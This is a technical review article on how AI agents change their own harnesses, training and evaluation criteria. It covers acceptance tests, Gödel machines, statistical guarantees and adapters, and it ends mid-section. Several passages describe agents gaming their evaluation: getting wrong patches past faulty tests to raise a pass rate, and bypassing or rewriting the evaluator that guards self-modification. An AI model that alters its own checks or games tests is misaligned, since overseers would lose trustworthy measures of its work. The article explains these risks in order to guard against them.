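# Self-modification by AI agents: how they change their architecture, training and evaluation criteria

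## What an agent is made of and what changing itself means

In artificial intelligence, self-modification is a lasting change that a program makes to itself. Today, the programs that do this are mostly agents, which use a language model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal, such as fixing a bug in a piece of software. Some agents can change the code around the model, the model's training, or the criteria they use to judge their own work. The idea predates these agents. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical design called the Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Present-day agents rely on tests instead of proofs, so their ability to improve depends heavily on the quality of those tests.

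### A coding agent and its parts

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a common kind of coding agent. The agent receives a copy of a software project and an issue, a user's written description of something that does not work. It must produce a patch, a set of edits to the code that fixes the problem.

The agent is built around a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, a neural network with about nine billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model only turns text into more text, and the code around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. Zhang and colleagues used a harness named SWE-agent, but the mechanism is easiest to see in a stripped-down relative, mini-swe-agent. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) describes the model as first writing out what to do next and then writing one or more operating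 system commands. The harness runs the commands in an isolated environment and returns their output to the model, which then writes its next step. The agent in that study had at most 75 steps.

The scoring rule consists of tests, small programs that run the project's code and check the result. Tests that failed before the patch must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. *SERA* (2026) gives the same rule for SWE-bench, the standard benchmark of real software issues. A patch scores 1 if it meets both conditions and 0 otherwise. The agent sees the issue and the project but never the tests.

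Weights and harness fail in different ways. *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that rejects a valid command because of a bug in the code that reads the model's output. More training may teach the model to avoid that command, but the bug remains. A model can also misread a test failure even when the harness works perfectly. The paper's agent solved 20.3% of 110 recent software tasks when only the weights had changed, 21.2% when only the harness had changed, and 27.6% when both had changed together.

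### How reinforcement learning changes the weights

The remaining part is the training procedure, which for this agent is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and score. The policy, the rule that picks the next action, is the model itself, which gives every possible next piece of text a probability. The agent chooses partly at random, so several attempts at the same task come out differently. The scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The update then adjusts the weights to make the text in well-rewarded attempts more probable and the text in the others less probable.

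Zhang and colleagues used a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares attempts at the same task with one another. In the form that Chen and colleagues write out, the advantage *A* of attempt *i* is its reward *R* minus the average reward of its group of *k* attempts:

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₖ) / *k*

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average score is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *k* attempts contains both outcomes with probability 1 − *p*ᵏ − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For eight attempts, that is about one in three when *p* is 5% and over 99% when *p* is 50%. The model therefore learns little from tasks far beyond its ability. One training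 run by Zhang and colleagues had 80 rounds of 16 tasks with eight attempts each, or 10,240 attempts.

### Architecture, training and evaluation criteria

The division of self-modification into three kinds comes from *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and Zhu, 2026), a paper on robots and other agents with physical bodies. It groups changes to a model's architecture, optimisation strategies and evaluation criteria under the name "model self-evolution". The division also fits the coding agent.

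An agent's architecture is the arrangement of its parts. In the neural network, it covers the modules and the router, which selects the modules that process each input. It makes sense to count the harness code too, since that code determines what the model sees and can do. An agent might change its architecture by attaching an adapter (a small set of trainable weights added to a model whose own weights stay frozen) or by writing itself a better tool for editing files.

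Training covers the data, the reward, the update rule and settings such as the number of attempts per task. Evaluation criteria are the means of judging a piece of work, such as a test suite, a rubric listing what a good answer contains, or a model judge (a language model that scores outputs). They also include the acceptance rule, which determines whether a proposed change is kept. Training and evaluation overlap at the reward. The coding agent's reward comes from the hidden tests, so changing those tests would change both what the model learns and how good it appears.

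Feng and colleagues call model self-evolution "the most under-explored and least mature" component of their framework. They say most existing work is limited to routing between modules, combining adapters, having a model revise its own answers, or using models as judges. They also find few theoretical guarantees that such changes remain stable and safe.

### The cycle of proposing and testing

Most experiments on self-modification follow the same cycle, whichever part of the agent changes. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) name its stages bootstrap, propose, evaluate, commit and serve. People first set up a working agent. The meta agent, the part of the system that proposes changes, then reads the record of earlier attempts and writes a modification. The system applies the modification to a copy, so that a bad edit cannot disable the original,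 and runs the copy on a set of tasks. An acceptance rule determines whether the system keeps the modified copy. The surviving agent then goes into service and supplies the record for the next round.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a compact example called SICA, built from ordinary Python code and commercial language models. In each round, the system runs its newest version on a set of benchmarks and stores the result in an archive of all earlier versions. It then instructs the best version so far to study the archive, find an improvement and implement it. The edited code becomes the next version, while the models' weights stay the same.

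"Best" needs a definition, and Robeyns and colleagues supplied one. With *s* for the benchmark score between 0 and 1, *c* for the cost in dollars and *t* for the time in seconds per problem, the utility is

*U* = 0.5*s* + 0.25(1 − min(1, *c*/10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, *t*/300))

and an agent that runs out of time keeps only half of it. The formula is sensible, and it also shows how much a criterion can hide. An agent that solves every problem at $10 apiece in just under five minutes has a utility of about 0.5. So would an agent that gave up at once, at no cost, on every problem. Nothing suggests that SICA drifted that way, but a cycle of this kind can only favour what its formula counts.

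### Who makes the change

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the agent's weights changed, but researchers wrote the training program, picked the tasks and started the run. Koch (2026) argues in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* that a model altered by an external trainer has been modified but has not modified itself. If the system is defined to include both the model and its training program, then that larger system does modify itself. Koch objects that this changes the subject and establishes nothing stronger about the model.

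Harnesses, too, can be changed by the agent itself or by another system. In the system of Chen and colleagues, a separate and more capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrites the harness's prompts, tools and even main loop, while reinforcement learning updates the weights of the smaller model that does the tasks. The larger model is not allowed to change the training framework or the general format of the agent's actions, and the evaluator stays fixed. Another model and a human-designed outer program therefore improve the agent. In ADAS, an earlier system, a fixed meta agent edited a different agent, so Robeyns and colleagues decline to call ADAS self-improving. In SICA, the agent that does the tasks also edits the code, so a better editing tool can help it make the next edit.

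There is also the matter of how deep a change goes. Feng and colleagues separate adaptation, in which a given system adjusts its behaviour, from self-evolution, which alters the system that produces the behaviour. Ordinary learning of weights under a fixed procedure falls on the adaptation side. Koch has a finer scale with four degrees, which look like this for a coding agent:

| What changes | Example in a coding agent | What stays fixed |
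|---|---|---|
| Nothing lasting | It repairs a fault and ends the session as it began | Weights, harness, training procedure, criteria |
| A local rule | Training adjusts the weights | The update rule and the reward |
| A control rule or the means of change | The agent rewrites its harness or its training program | The criterion for accepting the rewrite |
| The criterion itself | The agent revises the standard by which it accepts changes | Some other standard, at least while it judges the revision |

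Koch calls the difficulty in the last row the evaluative lock. If an agent uses its old criterion to approve a new one, the old criterion still determines what it accepts. If it uses a third criterion, the origin of that criterion has to be explained. Koch knows of no uncontroversial case of an artificial system revising its own criterion.

Definitions vary in strictness. Lin and colleagues require three things of a self-evolving agent: some signal of success must guide its changes, the changes must outlast the session, and the agent must decide when and what to change without a person approving each step. An agent that merely saves every conversation fails the first requirement, and a model that people tune by hand fails the third. Stricter authors reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also change the process that produces later changes.

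Many published systems meet only the weaker sense. Most of the work reviewed in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) achieves self-improvement, but little of it alters the improvement process. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) finds that systems which evolve solutions or agent designs mostly keep the human-written outer rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) made the widest count, classifying 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed, external evaluator, usually with a person auditing the outcome. These results still have value, but a rising score is evidence about the agent and not yet about its ability to improve agents. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress this gap in *What Improves, Who Drives It*. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*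 (2026) recommends keeping separate version records for the system, its update procedure and its judge, so that a reader can see which of them changed.

### Training, selection and held-out tasks

An agent can score well on tasks because it has become more capable, or because the self-modification cycle has fitted it to those particular tasks. Researchers therefore divide their tasks by use. Training tasks supply the experience used to make a change. Researchers use selection tasks to choose which of several candidates to keep. A held-out test consists of tasks that played no part in making or selecting the change, though many papers use the term loosely and call their selection tasks "held-out".

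Zhang and colleagues trained on 512 tasks, used 100 others for selection, and reported results on 397 further tasks and on a second benchmark, none from a software project that appeared in training. On one training set, the agent's score on the selection tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 rounds and fell to 48.0% by round 80, so the researchers reported results for an earlier snapshot of that model.

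*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes an agent that could rewrite only its own written instructions, while the model's weights, the tasks and the acceptance rule stayed fixed. The agent drew lessons from one set of tasks, and a new version replaced the best so far only if it scored strictly higher on a second set. On simulated household tasks, this raised success on a third, unused test set from 64.6% to 69.3%. When the researchers removed the selection step, the agent scored 100% on the tasks it had learned from but 33 points lower on the test set. On other benchmarks, the instructions brought no clear gain, and the selection rule mainly prevented harm. A rival method that rewrites its notes without such a check scored 0.14 on a simulated shopping benchmark, where the unmodified agent scored 0.43.

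Selection tasks become less reliable with reuse, however. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested the usual rule, which is to keep a change if the score goes up, over repeated rounds on the same 40 problems. One extra correct answer raises the score by 2.5 points, so a useless change will often pass by luck alone. A separate model proposed edits to the prompt of a small language model that solved school mathematics problems, and each accepted edit was audited on 120 fresh problems. When the proposals included one edit known to be valuable, 30–42% of the edits the rule accepted brought no gain on the audit, and 10–33% did harm. When no real gain was available, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points.

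ZayxShawn's remedy is to require more evidence before accepting a change. The old and new versions attempt the same problems, and only problems that exactly one of them solves count. A running stake starts at 1, grows by half each time the new version solves such a problem, and halves each time the old one does. The system accepts the change once the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins if the new version never loses. A change that is no better than the old version has at most a 5% chance of ever being accepted, but that bound applies to each proposal separately, not to a whole series of them. The experiments cover only prompt edits, so the case for using this method on larger changes rests on argument.

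Even with a careful selection rule, gains may not carry over to new tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the gains of evolved harnesses shrank markedly or vanished on new tasks. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) followed sixteen lineages, each a series of versions descended from one starting agent, and found that ten improved on tasks excluded from the feedback.

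The score an agent earns in training is an even worse guide, because it depends on tests that may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had two language models examine the hidden tests of 2,001 training tasks and checked the suspected errors by running code. In 55% of the tasks, at least one test rejected correct fixes. In one task, the issue specified a warning message but not its wording, and the hidden test accepted only the original programmers' exact wording. Two of eight attempts matched that wording and passed, and four others failed only because they didn't match it. Wrong fixes also passed, making up about a quarter of the distinct passing patches on the tasks that survived the audit.

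The researchers then trained the same model on differently prepared task sets. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved produced the highest training reward but no average gain over the original tasks on the held-out benchmarks. Replacing or repairing tasks with faulty tests raised the held-out scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points, respectively. Stricter tests lowered the reward by about 13 points on the tasks that received them but had no detectable effect on the held-out scores. The held-out benchmarks can also contain faulty tests, which Zhang and colleagues assume affect all the training sets equally.

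In that study, people chose the tasks, hid the tests from the agent and later checked whether the tests were correct. An agent that modifies itself may come to do some of this work, choosing its own practice tasks or grading its own answers. The evidence for every such change has to show how we know the changed agent is better and who controls the test.

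## Theory: when a change to oneself can be shown to be an improvement

A mathematical proof would be the strongest evidence that a modified agent is better than the original. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine around such proofs. Most later theory uses statistical tests instead. These sometimes approve a useless change, but people can set a limit in advance on how often that happens.

### The Gödel machine

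*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that runs for a lifetime of *T* steps. Its initial software consists of an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning program, that interacts with the outside world, and a proof searcher that looks for proofs that some rewrite of the software would be worthwhile. A rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

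"Worthwhile" has an exact meaning here. The machine's utility at time *t* is the total reward it can expect from then until the end of its life:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env*]

where *s* is the complete internal state of the machine, *Env* is the state of its environment and *r* is the reward at each step. Searching for proofs has a cost in this formula, because the machine could have spent the same time earning reward.

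The searcher starts from axioms, which are statements it may use without proof. Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory. Environment axioms restrict how the world may respond to the machine's outputs. One might be that the world follows some unknown probability distribution from a known set. Reward and utility axioms define what counts as reward, the penalty for computation and how to calculate the total. Further axioms contain the machine's own initial code, along with ordinary arithmetic and probability theory. The axioms can include this code without circularity because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

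The searcher then runs many small programs that write proofs line by line. Each line must be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a rule of inference, or record something the machine has observed in its own memory. While writing a proof, such a program can also write a candidate rewrite. The machine carries out the rewrite only if the proof ends in a statement of this form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

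*u*(switch to the rewrite at time *t*₁) > *u*(keep the present software at time *t*₁)

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the search might find later, because keeping the present software means continuing the search. Suppose a rewrite would double the machine's speed today but rule out a tenfold gain that the searcher would soon have found. The inequality may then be false, in which case a machine with consistent axioms could not prove it. A machine that does prove it has shown that switching now is better than waiting for anything its searcher would produce later. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. It is optimal relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher, so a better program may still exist.

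### Why useful proofs are out of reach

Some target theorems are easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime to install. The proof only has to show that utility is higher with the rewrite than without it, not calculate either value exactly.

A coding agent is a much harder case. A proof that a new prompt or a new set of weights will earn more reward would need axioms about the issues that users will submit and about how nine billion weights will respond to them. Nobody knows how to write such axioms so that they are both true and strong enough to settle the comparison. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the difficulty to the lack of the required model of a complex learning system and of the proof that would follow from it. Randomness is not an obstacle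 in itself, since the axioms can include probabilities.

The search is also slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to a probability that shrinks with their length. Its running time grows at the best possible rate as problems get harder, but it is multiplied by a constant equal to one divided by the probability of the program that succeeds. If that program is 30 instructions long and the language has ten instructions, the constant is 10³⁰. At a billion steps per second, the search would take about 30 trillion years. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but the initial searcher would have to find the first such rewrite.

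Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the Gödel machine must also pass over some rewrites that would help, because it cannot prove that they would. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this limit because he thinks humans cannot do much without a proof either. But engineers often adopt unproved changes because they worked when tried, and so does the Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system that evaluates rewrites by benchmark scores.

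### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

Another difficulty arises when the rewritten agent will itself act on proofs. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system *T* and considers building a successor that takes an action only after proving in *T* that the action is safe. Because the agent cannot foresee every action the successor might take, it must accept a general principle before approving the successor, namely that any action proved safe in *T* is safe.

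*T* cannot establish principles of this kind about itself. If *T* could prove "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could combine this with its proof that 0 ≠ 1 and conclude that it never proves 0 = 1. That would be a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this strength. Löb's theorem shows more generally that, for every statement φ, *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ.

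*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) named this problem the Löbian obstacle. An agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, since a strong system can prove a weaker one consistent, but each generation would then have to reason less powerfully than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) points out that a machine about to edit its own code cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the edit is sound. The problem is less severe if the successor is allowed only to think, not to act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean protecting some of its code from rewriting.

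None of this refutes Schmidhuber's theorem, which assumes that the axioms are consistent and covers only rewrites for which the machine finds a proof. But the obstacle suggests that proofs will be hardest to find for the most ambitious rewrites, which hand control to a new proof searcher.

One proposed answer is probabilistic reasoning, to which Löb's theorem does not apply. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) model an agent that chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy is a table that lists an action for every possible observation, and some actions rewrite other entries in the table. For any table with such actions, however, another table contains the rewritten entries from the start and produces the same outward behaviour. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two tables are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify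 itself.

Demski and his co-authors find this unsatisfying, because an agent that picks the whole table at once never has to trust a later decision that it could not predict. They prove another version for an agent that chooses one action at a time, but that proof assumes that the agent's separate choices never work against one another, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". Both theorems give conditions under which an agent has no reason to change, but they don't show how an agent could recognise a change for the better.

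### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Tests avoid these logical problems but bring in luck. Suppose a meta agent produces 100 candidate versions of an agent, each of which truly solves 50% of tasks, and each candidate attempts 50 tasks. The standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true accuracy, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.071

or about 7 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best candidate will look about 68% accurate. On fresh tasks, it would solve about 50% again.

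Comparing only two versions is also harder than it looks. Suppose each version attempts its own *n* tasks and the new one scores 5 points higher. With accuracies near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/*n*). The usual 95% threshold requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors, so

*n* = 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 770

tasks for each version. Even then, a version that is truly 5 points better would pass only about half the time. Raising its chance to 80% takes about 1,570 tasks each. Giving both versions the same tasks is cheaper. If exactly one of them succeeds on 20% of the tasks, about 300 shared tasks are enough to reach the threshold.

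*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of AIDE², a system that rewrites the harness of a research agent while the language models, tasks, spending limit and selection rule stay fixed. The run produced 100 versions, including the starting agent, and seven of them in turn set a new best score, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. Even if all 100 versions were equally good and luck alone ordered their scores, we would expect later versions to beat the best score so far about four times (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2).

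To test whether the gains carry over to other tasks, Srikanth and colleagues relied not on the rising score but on four benchmarks that had played no part in selection. Both of the later versions they tested beat the starting agent on these benchmarks. The final version did best on two of them and a version from the middle of the run did best on the other two, so a higher selection score did not reliably identify the better of two strong agents.

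Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested the simplest acceptance rule, which keeps any edit that scores higher on a validation sample. Their system could edit a harness's reasoning steps, routing, memory and workflow, while the language model, the method of proposing edits and the acceptance rule stayed fixed. They ran it five times, for 30 rounds each, on every combination of two models and three benchmarks. On average, 45.59% of the accepted edits brought no improvement on 300 separate test examples. Because the test used only 300 examples, this figure is uncertain for edits with small effects.

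### Spending a fixed error budget

ZayxShawn's test, described in the previous section, limits the chance of accepting a useless change to 5% per proposal. Over 100 useless proposals, the chance of at least one false acceptance could exceed 99%. Wu and colleagues limit the chance of error over the agent's whole lifetime. They call their framework the statistical Gödel machine because a statistical certificate replaces Schmidhuber's proof.

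People first choose a total budget δ, say 5%. Before the *k*-th attempt to confirm a change, the system sets aside a share of it, for example

α*ₖ* = δ / [*k*(*k* + 1)]

The first attempt has at most a 2.5% chance of ending in a false acceptance, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These limits never add up to more than 5%, however long the series runs. Each attempt counts toward that total whether or not the system accepts the change. The chance of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the separate chances, so with at least 95% probability, every change the system adopts is a real improvement on the chosen measure.

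In each attempt, the system freezes the old and new versions and scores both on newly sampled tasks. One suitable test uses a running stake like ZayxShawn's, and the system accepts the change once the stake reaches 1/αₖ, which is 40 for the first attempt and 2,200 for the tenth. If the stake grows by half with each win, the new version needs at least 10 wins in the first attempt and 19 in the tenth.

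Later improvements therefore become harder to adopt. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their test would accept one modest but real improvement, using at most 512 comparisons per attempt. It would do so 28.7% of the time at a 5% error level, but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter level used for the tenth attempt. No test could exceed 14.6% at that stricter level with the same amount of data. They also prove that, under a certain limit on the strength of evidence from each attempt, the expected number of accepted changes is finite even if the agent runs forever. To keep improving forever under a fixed budget, an agent would need ever stronger evidence.

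To demonstrate the procedure, they trained a small image classifier. The program could continue training at one of three learning rates, which set the size of each weight update, while people fixed the network design, the data and the acceptance test. The program chose the most promising result and compared it with the current classifier on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. In the first attempt, the new classifier was right and the old one wrong on 3,941 draws, and the reverse was true on 954, so the program adopted the new one. In the second, the counts were 401 and 405, so the program kept the current classifier, although the candidate had scored 0.4 percentage points higher during development. On a separate set of images, the adopted change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the rejected one would have added 0.04 points. This single run, with two decisions, shows that the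 procedure works as described, but not how often it errs.

Wu and colleagues simulated a program that chose settings for a numerical calculation, where they knew the true value of every setting. When the program accepted any change that did better on eight tasks, it accepted at least one worthless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the error budget, it accepted none in any run, but needed about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test for each change also made no errors, and it needed fewer evaluations than the budget. In other simulations, the lifetime budget did reduce errors, mostly by avoiding changes that had no effect, but the agents also missed useful changes and so ended with lower scores.

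The budget was too strict in Gao and colleagues' harness experiments. One version of the statistical Gödel machine's test accepted no edits, and another accepted three across all the runs. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected proportion of bad edits among those accepted, rather than the chance of accepting even one. Each acceptance adds to the error budget for later edits. With TRUST, the share of accepted edits that brought no improvement fell to 2.78%, and test scores rose by an average of 24.84 points.

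The simple rule finished close behind, with an average gain of about 23.6 points over the same six settings. Nearly half of its accepted edits could therefore be worthless without much effect on the result after 30 rounds. TRUST's formal guarantee is far weaker than its measured performance. In the settings used, it allowed up to 30% of accepted edits to be bad, and it counted an edit as bad only if it lowered the true score by at least 10 points. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing validation tasks, and the researchers have no method for finding its exact size from data.

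### When a changed harness is reliably better

A meta agent usually works from failures, and an edit that repairs them may break something else. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate how large the repair must be to make up for the damage. They assume a fixed language model, a fixed reward between 0 and 1, and tasks drawn from one unchanging distribution. The validation tasks must be a fair sample of that distribution, and the reference data must be renewed after each adopted change.

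Let *Z* be the current agent's failure rate. The overall gain from an edit is then

gain = *Z* × (average gain on failed tasks) + (1 − *Z*) × (average change on the other tasks)

The theory treats every change on the tasks the agent already handled as a possible loss. If *Z* is the share of tasks the agent fails and the average size of those changes is at most δ, the edit is an improvement whenever *Z* times the average gain on failed tasks exceeds (1 − *Z*)δ. For example, if an agent fails 30% of tasks and an edit shifts its results on the rest by up to 5 points on average, the edit is an improvement if it raises results on the failed tasks by more than about 11.7 points on average. These quantities are estimates, so the acceptance rule adds a margin for the error in each one.

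Four main results follow from this set-up:

- An edit that meets the condition is certain to raise the expected reward, by at least the difference between the two sides.
- The acceptance rule, which works from estimates, adopts an edit that falls short of its promised gain only with a small probability, which people can calculate in advance.
- Progress depends on the supply of good edits as well as on the test. If each proposal has a 1% chance of qualifying, a pool of 100 contains a qualifying edit about 63% of the time, and no amount of testing can raise that figure.
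- Guaranteed gains add up over successive changes, even though each agent shapes the proposals that follow. The errors allowed at each step add up too, so people must fix a limit for the whole run.

The rule also has a ceiling. It cannot approve any further improvement once the agent's expected reward reaches

1 − (1 − *Z*)δ − ε

where ε combines the estimation errors. Take δ and ε to be 5 points each and the reward to be 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks is then just under its ceiling of 90.5%. One that succeeds on 95% is already above its ceiling of about 90.3%, although better versions of it may exist. The ceiling comes partly from the rule's pessimism about tasks that already went well. Cai and colleagues give a second rule that measures each candidate's actual losses on those tasks and can approve changes beyond the ceiling. They also construct a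 case in which a successful first change leaves the agent unable to propose another good one.

### The tension between utility and learnability

Everything so far concerns the approval of single changes. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) considers where a long series of approved changes can lead. The agent in the paper learns to classify examples and can enlarge the family of rules it chooses from. A family's capacity, called its VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way.

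Wang and colleagues' simplest example is an agent that sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever doing so raises its utility. A higher degree never fits the training data worse. With 50 distinct training examples, a polynomial of degree 49 can match any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent will classify the next example correctly. Each change has raised the agent's utility, but the agent now has too little data for the range of rules it can express, a conflict that Wang and colleagues call the utility–learning tension.

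Their main theorem states that learning remains guaranteed if and only if the set of all rules that the agent could reach through its own changes has a finite capacity. Learning here means that, with enough data, the agent will come close to the best rule it can reach. The theorem assumes that all examples come independently from one fixed source, but the guarantee holds whatever that source is. The theorem also covers changes of architecture, since a new architecture matters here only through the rules it makes available.

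Under one safe rule, an agent accepts a change only if its error on validation data falls by a set margin beyond the estimation error and the new model family stays inside a larger one whose capacity people limited before anyone saw those data. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least the margin, so the changes must eventually stop. An agent that starts with a 30% error rate, can reach 10% at best and uses a margin of 2 percentage points can make at most ten changes.

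The theorem is a worst-case result, and it is unclear how much it matters in practice. Large neural networks can often fit random labels and still do well on new examples, so an agent may learn well without the guarantee. A finite capacity can also be too large for the guarantee to be useful. A 100-kilobyte harness is one of at most 2^800,000 possible programs, which limits the capacity to 800,000. By the formula that Wang and colleagues use, ignoring constants, reducing the estimation error to 10 percentage points would then take about 80 million validation examples.

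### Knowing when learning is complete

An agent may also learn a task correctly without being able to tell that it has. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, studies when an agent that learns a yes-or-no rule by questioning a teacher can do without the teacher with no risk of later error. The agent may rewrite the program that chooses its questions, but a protected component stores the answers and checks whether they are sufficient. The theory assumes that the teacher is always right and that the agent knows in advance which family the rule belongs to.

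Lu's example uses the last three binary digits of a number, which stand for ones, twos and fours. The true rule is to answer 1 if exactly one of the ones and twos digits is 1. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6 and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. A different rule, which is to answer with the fours digit, gives the same three answers but a different answer for the number 1. The third question added no information because its answer followed from the first two. If the agent had asked about 1 instead, the three answers would have determined the rule for every number.

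For rules of this kind, the agent can do without the teacher exactly when its questions cover every independent direction in which the inputs can vary. If there are *r* such directions, *r* questions are enough, and in the worst case no method can succeed with fewer. But someone must supply a correct description of the directions, because Lu proves that no program can always work them out from arbitrary code. Such a program would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will stop. This holds even when there are only two candidate rules, since a search for an input on which they differ may never end if they are the same rule. The result does not apply where someone can analyse the family of rules directly, as in the three-digit example, and Lu does not set a limit on practical improvement.

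In Lu's experiments, when only 1% of inputs came from the full range, a rule that required complete coverage for certainty released the teacher in 4.8% of trials, because the rare inputs seldom appeared. A statistical rule that allowed a 2% error rate released the teacher in 90.7% of trials, and the resulting agents erred on 0.3% of inputs on average. An agent that received the list of directions reached certainty every time.

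### The standard that a theorem takes as given

All these results depend on a standard of success that people supply. Schmidhuber's theorem holds for any utility function that someone can write down, including a bad one. If the function rewards passing tests rather than fixing software, the provably best rewrite is whichever passes the most tests. The machine could replace its utility function, but it would use the old function to decide whether to accept the replacement, which is the evaluative lock that Koch describes.

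Statistical certificates have the same problem, and more data does not fix it. A coding agent might correctly fix 50% of issues, while a new version correctly fixes only 45% but also gets wrong patches past faulty tests on another 10%. The new version therefore passes 55% of the time. With enough tasks, the statistical Gödel machine would almost certainly adopt it, and this would not count as an error, because the certificate covers only the pass rate. The sharpening theorem for models that train on their own majority answers has a similar gap, because it describes a model settling on the answer it already gives most often, which may be wrong.

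The guarantees also fail if the agent can bypass or alter the test. Wu and colleagues require the evaluator, the confirmation data and the record of the error budget to be in a protected layer that no candidate change can bypass or rewrite. Wang and colleagues require the same protection for their two conditions, since an agent might raise its utility by weakening them. If the agent may revise its acceptance rule, another rule must govern that revision, and they leave open how this chain of rules should end.

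## Experiments on adapters that a model adds, selects and removes

The guarantees above hold only if an agent cannot alter its own test. Experiments with adapters meet this condition because people keep the test and the main network fixed, and only small modules attached to the network change. In most of these systems, a rule written by people determines when to add a module, but in one recent system the model itself does.

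### Low-rank adapters

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. In each layer, a token is a vector *x*, a list of numbers, which the model multiplies by large matrices of weights. A low-rank adapter, usually called a LoRA, leaves such a matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. The adapted matrix is *W* + *BA*. Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning*, write the output of the layer as

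*h* = *Wx* + (α/*r*)*BAx*

where *r* is the rank, the narrow dimension of the two thin matrices, and α is a constant that sets the size of the correction.

Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they add 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the original. *A* reduces the input to eight numbers, and *B* turns them into a correction to the output. The correction can therefore vary in at most eight independent directions, which limits what one adapter can learn. Deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly.

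### Routing a token through two experts

A mixture of adapters attaches several of them to the same matrix. Each adapter is then called an expert, and a router gives expert *i* a weight *w*ᵢ that depends on the input. With the constant α/*r* absorbed into each *B*, the layer computes

*h* = *Wx* + *w*₁*B*₁*A*₁*x* + … + *w*ₙ*B*ₙ*A*ₙ*x*

Eight experts of rank 8 contain 524,288 weights. A simple router that turns the 4,096 input numbers into eight scores adds 32,768 more. Together they have 557,056 weights, about 3% as many as the original matrix.

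Suppose the router assigns a token a probability of 0.45 for the third expert, 0.30 for the sixth and less for each of the others. A layer that uses the top two experts rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1, which gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Now take a single number in the output. If *Wx* contributes 2.0 and the two experts propose corrections of 0.5 and −0.25, the result is

2.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.25) = 2.2

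The layer skips the other six experts, so routing and correction together add only about 1% to the multiplications that *W* requires. But skipped experts learn nothing from the token, so an expert that the router rarely picks may never become good enough to be picked.

### Selecting, composing and growing

Choosing one adapter from a fixed set, or blending several existing adapters as in the example above, affects only how the model handles the current input. Adding or removing adapters changes the architecture used for later inputs.

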